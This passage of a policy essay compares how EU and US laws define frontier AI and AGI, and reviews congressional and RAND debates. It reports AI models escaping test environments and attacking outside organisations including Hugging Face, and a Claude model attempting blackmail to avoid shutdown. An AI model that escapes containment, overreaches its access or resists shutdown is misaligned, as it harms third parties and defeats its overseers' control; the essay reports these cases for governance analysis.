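The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement measures. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. The EU had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it.

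The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is fairly small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

The office faced an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. MLex (2026) described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

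Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control.

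The Commission's first known requests have therefore focused on the most advanced models and on a danger from the "frontier" list, even though its powers also cover copyright and documentation. The incidents explain this focus better than any term does, because a regulator would have had to respond to AI agents hacking companies whatever terms its law used.

### Does the law cover a model before release?

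The AI Act may not apply to the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the models involved had not been released. The definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

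Several arguments suggest that the Act applies to models before their release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that is breaking into another company's computers is acting outside the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" for such cases. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. If a model will pass the computing threshold, its developer has to report this even before finishing training.

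The Commission also argues that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market. The preamble gives this some support. It treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a product for sale or use. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad, because the danger begins when the technology exists rather than when the public can use it.

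The argument based on the duty to assess risks from development seems the strongest of these, since that duty is in the binding text and plainly refers to the period before release. A company could still argue that an unreleased model isn't yet a "general-purpose AI model" in the legal sense.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can't keep models off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. This conflicts with published accounts of the office's powers, which include recalls, although a recall would be of little use against a model that was never on sale.

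The uncertainty comes from the phrase "placing on the market", which the EU uses in its laws on ordinary products. A toy can't hurt customers before the manufacturer sells it, so it makes sense for the law to take effect at release. Release is a poorer proxy for danger when a model can attack outsiders while still inside a laboratory. This looks like what Maas calls governance misspecification, and replacing "general-purpose" with "frontier" would not have fixed it.

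In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

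## Frontier models in American law

Congress has not passed a counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so American rules for the most advanced AI models come from presidential orders and state laws. President Biden's 2023 order called these models "dual-use foundation models", and a 2024 California bill called them "covered models". California and New York now have laws on "frontier models". President Trump's June 2026 order is about "covered frontier models", which officials identify with a secret test.

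| Measure | Term | Which models | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order 14110 (2023) | Dual-use foundation model | Broadly trained models with dangerous abilities; reporting started at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Vetoed September 2024 |
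| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Trump's order 14409 (2026) | Covered frontier model | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | None; companies may give the government early access | Voluntary framework nearly final in late July 2026 |

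### From "dual-use" to "frontier"

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model by its danger. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that made danger part of the meaning of "frontier AI", had included all three a few months earlier, so Biden's officials evidently had the same worries, though they used a different term.

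Nobody could reliably tell which models met this definition, so the order set a temporary test. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better one, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order, unlike the EU's rules for general-purpose models, could cover small, specialised biology models. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

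The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, by Senator Scott Wiener, kept the 10^26 threshold and added a cost threshold of $100 million. The word "frontier" appeared in the bill's full title and in the name of a proposed regulator, the "Board of Frontier Models", which would have approved regular updates to the definition of a covered model. The bill was much stricter than Biden's order and would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill also placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

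Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. His objection to the scope therefore can't have been decisive by itself. The duties changed much more than the scope, since SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing and doesn't forbid them to release a model.

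Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it before or when releasing it. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the office their assessments of that risk. The law also protects whistleblowers.

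*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to harm, so the law makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use.

New York's RAISE Act nearly defined frontier models differently from California's SB 53. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million. It also covered models that cost at least $5 million and were trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation. Michigan legislators proposed a third test, based entirely on a company's spending. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a developer might have to follow a dozen different sets of rules, and suggested that states keep to common standards. Governor Kathy Hochul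 signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Some differences remain; for example, CSIS points out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Which harms count as catastrophic

SB 53 applies one test to the model and another to the harm. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risk as a significant risk, foreseeable by the developer, that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure "more than 50 people" or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control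 of its developer or user.

Many serious harms fail one test or the other. If someone used a small open model to make a pathogen that killed thousands of people, the deaths would not count, because the model was not a frontier model. If the most advanced chatbot in the world helped swindlers take $500 each from a million people, the model would qualify, but the losses would total $500 million, half the required amount, and would come from a million separate frauds.

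The figures seem to be a matter of judgment, since they differ from bill to bill. New York's 2025 bill required 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's SB 53 requires more than 50. SB 1047 had set its damage figure at $500 million, half of SB 53's $1 billion. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic uses SB 53's figures.

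The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how high SB 53's thresholds are. A California Assembly committee, quoting Politico, reported that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. An incident without physical injury or catastrophic harm counts as critical under the law only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's models broke out during a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could argue about whether the company had to report the incident.

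California leaves most other harms to other laws. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists separate state laws on:

- children and companion chatbots
- privacy
- deepfakes
- fraud
- cybersecurity
- workers
- the government's own use of AI

California legislated on present harms and catastrophic ones at the same time, in different statutes. This counts against the fear that a government that adopts the word "frontier" will neglect everything else, though the list comes from a press release and some of the laws on it may be weak.

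The expert report that shaped SB 53 provides better evidence of narrowing. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders to help the state develop an approach to generative AI, a broad category that includes any system that produces text, images, audio or video. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) interpreted this as a request about frontier models and focused mainly on those. They left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. Some commenters on the draft wanted more about work and particular uses of AI, but the final version listed these topics as out of scope.

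The governor asked about a broad subject and got an answer about a narrower one. The word "frontier" in the working group's name may have helped to narrow it, but the group would probably have concentrated on the largest models under any name, because the request came with the veto of a bill about them. Some commenters also had trouble telling "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" apart.

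### Why the law counts operations

Bommasani and colleagues considered four kinds of threshold. These are based on the developer (its revenue or number of employees), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model's abilities, or its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. They advised lawmakers to choose whichever matches the law's purpose. A law meant to prevent cyberattacks could use tests of hacking ability, and one meant to spare start-ups could exempt companies with low revenue.

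Training compute has practical advantages. Companies can estimate it before training begins, there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, and outsiders such as data-centre operators may be able to check it. Outside checks matter because companies may not volunteer that a law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which can lead to widespread non-compliance.

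Training compute is a poor guide to risk. It doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount a developer needs. Models increasingly do extra computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations misses. It is also unclear how to count the operations behind a model that learned from a larger model's output. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone. If they used it at all, it would probably work best as a simple first filter to find models that need closer review.

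SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It defines frontier models by compute alone, with no closer assessment afterwards, and places heavier duties on companies with higher revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using general measures of company size, because small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. But the revenue test does protect start-ups, an aim that Bommasani and colleagues accepted as legitimate.

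DeepSeek also shows how far the legal meaning of "frontier" can be from the ordinary one. Bommasani and colleagues named its R1 model as one of the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

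Training the base model for DeepSeek's R1 took about a thirtieth of the computation set as California's threshold, and the further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. R1 therefore falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model, although the report behind the law called it one.

California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must favour definitions that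 companies can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended considering all three criteria.

The department can only make recommendations, so the Legislature would have to pass another law to change the threshold. SB 1047 would have let an agency change it by regulation. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from a legal research institute, agreed that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. It added that governments manage to regulate every other field despite uncertain definitions.

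### A model between two thresholds

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a chatbot with 6 × 10^25 operations and has never trained anything larger. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk because it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the company because the state's threshold is 10^26, and revenue matters only for a company that is already a frontier developer.

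The company then improves the chatbot with another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total under SB 53 includes the original training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes the chatbot a frontier model and the company a large frontier developer.

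The company could also come under the law without changing the chatbot. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The company would therefore qualify as soon as it began a separate training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations, although the chatbot, at 6 × 10^25, would still not be a frontier model.

The distinction between the developer and the model has become important because of *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how Anthropic's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. These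 were frontier models in the everyday sense but apparently not under California's legal definition.

SB 53's rule about later training probably doesn't bring them back in. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26.

Anthropic is almost certainly still covered. Kaplan was describing most of the models, not all, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thought that the largest, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million, so it must keep publishing its safety framework, assessing catastrophic risk and reporting incidents.

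But these duties concern only Anthropic's frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a report when it released a Claude model below the threshold, and an attack by that model on someone's computers would not count as a critical safety incident. The model could not pose a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, because the definition mentions only frontier models. Anthropic may well apply the same precautions to all its models, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

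SB 53 leaves a bigger gap for other companies. If Anthropic can set records with fewer than 10^26 operations, a competitor with similar methods could do the same without ever training a larger model, and the law would not apply to that company. California's threshold could become a case of governance misspecification, like the old limits on computer exports.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because more companies will be able to afford such training every year. But Kaplan's figures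 are still a good argument for the lower threshold, since the higher one already misses some of the best models in the world. No single threshold can cover every leading model that was trained efficiently and also exclude every start-up that uses as much computation to build a worse one.

Safety advocates criticized the same bill from the other side. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that they complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They objected to the government's powers under the bill, so a different definition of "frontier" would not have resolved their objection.

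Kaplan focused on another possible measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Pretraining loss would make a poor legal threshold by itself because it can miss differences in capability. In Kaplan's data, three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety problems. Anthropic prefers to judge finished models by what they can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

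### A secret test of ability

The federal government has already adopted a narrow test of ability. Trump's order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, came out on 2 June 2026, three months before order 14434 renamed AI. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

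Developers can ask whether a model they are still building would qualify. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The order gave officials 60 days to set this up. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was almost ready, but that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model and whether taking part was really voluntary. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a critical German account, says companies will probably feel unable to refuse and calls them "voluntold". It also explains "frontier models" as the most advanced large models, which is the ordinary meaning,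 but the order's definition depends on hacking ability, so an older or smaller model could meet it.

The two kinds of threshold cover different models. Under Trump's order, the chatbot with 6 × 10^25 operations would be a covered frontier model if it were good enough at hacking, as would any Claude model below California's threshold. A very large model without strong hacking skills would be a frontier model in California but not under the order, even if it could help to design a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. Biden's order listed all three dangers without calling the models "frontier", while Trump's uses the word but tests only for hacking ability. The word is compatible with either list, so the change in which risks count came from the definitions and their writers' priorities.

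Companies and the public can also challenge the result more easily under SB 53 than under Trump's order. SB 53's number is in a public statute, so a company can add up its own operations, argue with the state about what to include, go to court or lobby the Legislature. Under Trump's order the benchmark is secret, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can decline to take part as long as the framework stays voluntary. If Congress attached penalties to the same test, companies would face duties based on evidence they might never see. Outsiders already can't check whether the NSA has overlooked a dangerous model.

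Secrecy has a purpose, because a public test of hacking would show attackers which skills the government worries about most, and developers could train a model to do badly on it. Developers can also easily avoid a public compute threshold by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations. But the government could keep the individual test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it measures, the passing score and the names of the models that passed.

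California's compute threshold will become outdated, like the EU's, because training runs are growing and methods are improving. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, close to the EU's threshold. California's law would have stopped covering new models with that ability long before then.

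A test of ability is less affected by falling training costs, since a model that can break into a bank's computer systems can do so however little it cost to build. But the test needs constant review. Once most new models pass, it no longer shows which ones deserve attention, and officials have to decide whether to raise the passing score because defences have improved or keep it because the danger remains. The order requires them to "maintain" the benchmark without specifying how.

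Testing also comes late, because a company can only measure what a model can do once the model exists, whereas it can estimate the number of computing operations before training starts. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, but a compute threshold could have put duties on OpenAI from the first day of that model's training.

California may soon combine the two approaches. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California announced in November, include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent tests during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit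 AI that designs its own successors. If the Legislature agrees, some of California's safety rules would apply to models just below 10^26 operations, which are now exempt.

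## AGI and the race with China in Washington

American legislators use the term "frontier" in safety laws, but some of them talk about AGI in debates about national security. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a crash programme to build AGI first. Since then, members of Congress have connected AGI with the fear that China will build it first and the fear that nobody will be able to control it.

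### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. All twelve members approved the report.

The Commission wanted Congress to fund the programme and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill the government's orders before others. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, pointed out in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the original Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry.

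The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, so officials running the programme would have had trouble telling when they had succeeded. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal more simply, as AI that surpasses "anything China has created". The United States had arguably met that goal already, because the Commission judged that the country led the world in AI models.

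The Commission's evidence about China is in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go, the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024, China's premier announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy. The chapter also discusses military uses of AI and cites an estimate that China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion.

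All this shows that China wanted to lead in AI, but not that it planned to build AGI. The report mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends that the United States build it. Even so, another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Critics compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped justify a military build-up, but the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. Critics also noticed technical mistakes, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These mistakes matter less than the missing evidence, because a commissioner can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right that AGI would affect the balance of power.

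Better evidence of a race came from SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank on technology and national security, which named two Chinese institutes that openly aim to build AGI: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also noted that the United States had no national programme with AGI in its name. But several American companies had the same goal, and a research institute's ambition is much weaker evidence of a race than a government crash programme would be. Public documents can't rule out a secret Chinese programme.

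Kuiken had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. This argument did not depend on evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. It is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it would apply to almost any important technology. He gave Axios a different reason for choosing AGI, saying that it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". So the Commission seems to have chosen AGI because the AI industry was pursuing it, and to have treated it as urgent because of the rivalry with China.

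When asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. He did not say whether any government could control it.

At the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon", according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

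### Two fears in one hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing about why American AI must lead. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), members connect AGI with both fears, sometimes in the same speech.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He described the army as a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He was also working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

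The two fears in this speech are hard to reconcile. An army of machines that had escaped human control would endanger the CCP as well. The fears also favour different policies. Fear of coming second gives a government a reason to hurry, while fear of losing control gives it a reason to test more and perhaps to talk to its rival.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two separate races. The first was a contest with China for economic and military advantage, using AI as a tool. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He wanted the United States to compete hard in the first. For the second, he proposed a classified programme to test for loss of control, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

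Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that safety helps to sell AI, as airbags and seat belts help to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, agreed with Johnson that attention to safety could slow the country down, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

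Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Moran had asked about the threat from China, but Beall described a danger that would be just as great in an American laboratory.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, came closest to reconciling them. She asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system and so create an independent AGI that everyone would have to deal with. In that case, China's progress could be dangerous even if China never used its AI against anyone.

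The transcript also gives a rough idea of how much the term AGI mattered. Only three of the fourteen members who spoke used it. A fourth, Ritchie Torres, spoke of superintelligence instead, saying that the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. The chairman, John Moolenaar, talked about a "new Cold War" and a space race without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. Zach Nunn compared AI in general to the Manhattan Project. Clark, whose company avoids the term AGI, said that America could win the race to build "powerful AI".

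Without using the term AGI, members also worried about losing control of AI. Neal Dunn asked about an experiment in which a Claude model had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, and Clark described this as the kind of risk that powerful AI presents.

Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, welcomed the hearing as a sign that lawmakers were taking the risks seriously, although the hearing had focused on beating China. The newsletter was only cautiously optimistic, because Congress also seemed ready to block state AI laws for ten years.

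### AGI in the defence act

Congress put AGI into law six months later, but in a much weaker form than the Commission had recommended. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study how AI might develop (including towards AGI), what rival countries are doing, and how the Defense Department should adopt very advanced systems and manage their risks. The act therefore covers both fears, but it requires analysis and does not order anyone to build AGI.

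The steering committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the provision has changed policy. The provision's main effect so far is that defence officials have to plan for AGI.

### What members of Congress say

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, covers every member of Congress. Its author used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for the members' public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, members scored 0 if they never mentioned China, 50 if they cited it among other reasons, and 100 if they cited nothing else. The author compared the scores with a measure of each member's political ideology.

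Claude found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Only about 20 members took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties, but most members who talked about AI had relations with China in mind. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to care only about China.

The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously and briefly describes what each is worried about. Counting those descriptions shows that the parties are nearly equal in number but differ in their fears:

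| Main concern | Democrats and one independent | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or only losing to China | 1 | 6 |
| At least some concern about AI safety | 10 | 4 |

If these descriptions are right, politicians who believe in AGI do not all worry about the same danger. Republicans such as Nancy Mace and Pete Ricketts take AGI seriously but worry only about losing to China, while Bernie Sanders and the Republican Josh Hawley are concerned about safety.

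The author warned, though, that scores from a language model are noisy, and checked only some of them. The author also didn't do a systematic second pass for missed statements, so some of the 151 may have said something that Claude didn't find. The list appears to be incomplete, because it leaves out Torres, who called for a race to superintelligence at the hearing. It does include Moran, who asked there about AI that conducts its own research but never used the term AGI, so the scores measure something broader than use of the term. A commenter who works in policy added that a member can express concern about a problem and then oppose every bill that addresses it.

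For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read and coded about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Speakers, mostly from the technology industry, repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI promotes American values. Senators adopted these ideas, the last of which Leach calls "AI nationalism".

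The senators were sometimes less careful than the witnesses. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but expected no pause in development because companies were in a "gold rush". Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen democracy and open markets, in contrast to Chinese AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

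AGI came up in these hearings, for instance when the computer scientist Stuart Russell put its value at at least $14 quadrillion, but most of the statements Leach quotes are about AI in general. Senators were therefore already treating AI as a contest between national systems before the Commission recommended a race to AGI, mostly without using the term "AGI".

Leach chose quotations to illustrate each idea and did not report how often senators disagreed. Leach also set out to find industry influence, so the study may give too little weight to other reasons senators hold the same beliefs, including their concern about China. Still, Leach and the LessWrong post have different weaknesses, and both find that concern about China is common in Congress, including among politicians who say little about AGI.

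### When a definition changes the advice

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, has run exercises that come closer to showing how a definition affects policy advice. It now has a centre devoted to AGI, which has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

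*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants played officials who had to advise the president on a response, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. They first learned from intelligence reports that the CCP had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company said its system had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

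Participants had to judge whether these claims were true and whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, which were less divisive.

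The definition of AGI affected how much time participants thought they had. Suppose one participant thinks AGI is a system that can do most office work well, and another thinks it is a system that can design better AI without help. If the American company's system can do the office work but can't design better AI without help, the first participant will think AGI has arrived and the second will think there is still time to prepare. They could give the president different advice even if they agreed about what the system could do.

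*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, describes the result more strongly, saying that recommendations "varied dramatically" with participants' definitions of AGI and the lead time they expected. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the machines, so wording alone may not explain the 69-year gap. But an official who relied on the 2047 date would plan very differently from one who relied on 2116.

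RAND's result is some of the more direct evidence that a definition can change policy advice, but the exercises were not controlled experiments, because participants brought their own definitions instead of being randomly assigned one. Someone who already feared China might have chosen a definition that made AGI seem close, in which case the fear would explain both the definition and the advice. The published summary also doesn't give the number of participants who changed their recommendations or who held each definition. A better test would give similar groups the same scenario with different definitions and compare their advice.

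Two Moonshots can't show whether the term AGI makes people think of a race either, because the scenario started with China racing. Other exercises in the series were about different dangers, so an institution with AGI in its name can evidently study much more than competition with China. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. RAND's Girven says participants have also faced economic disruption and rogue AI agents.

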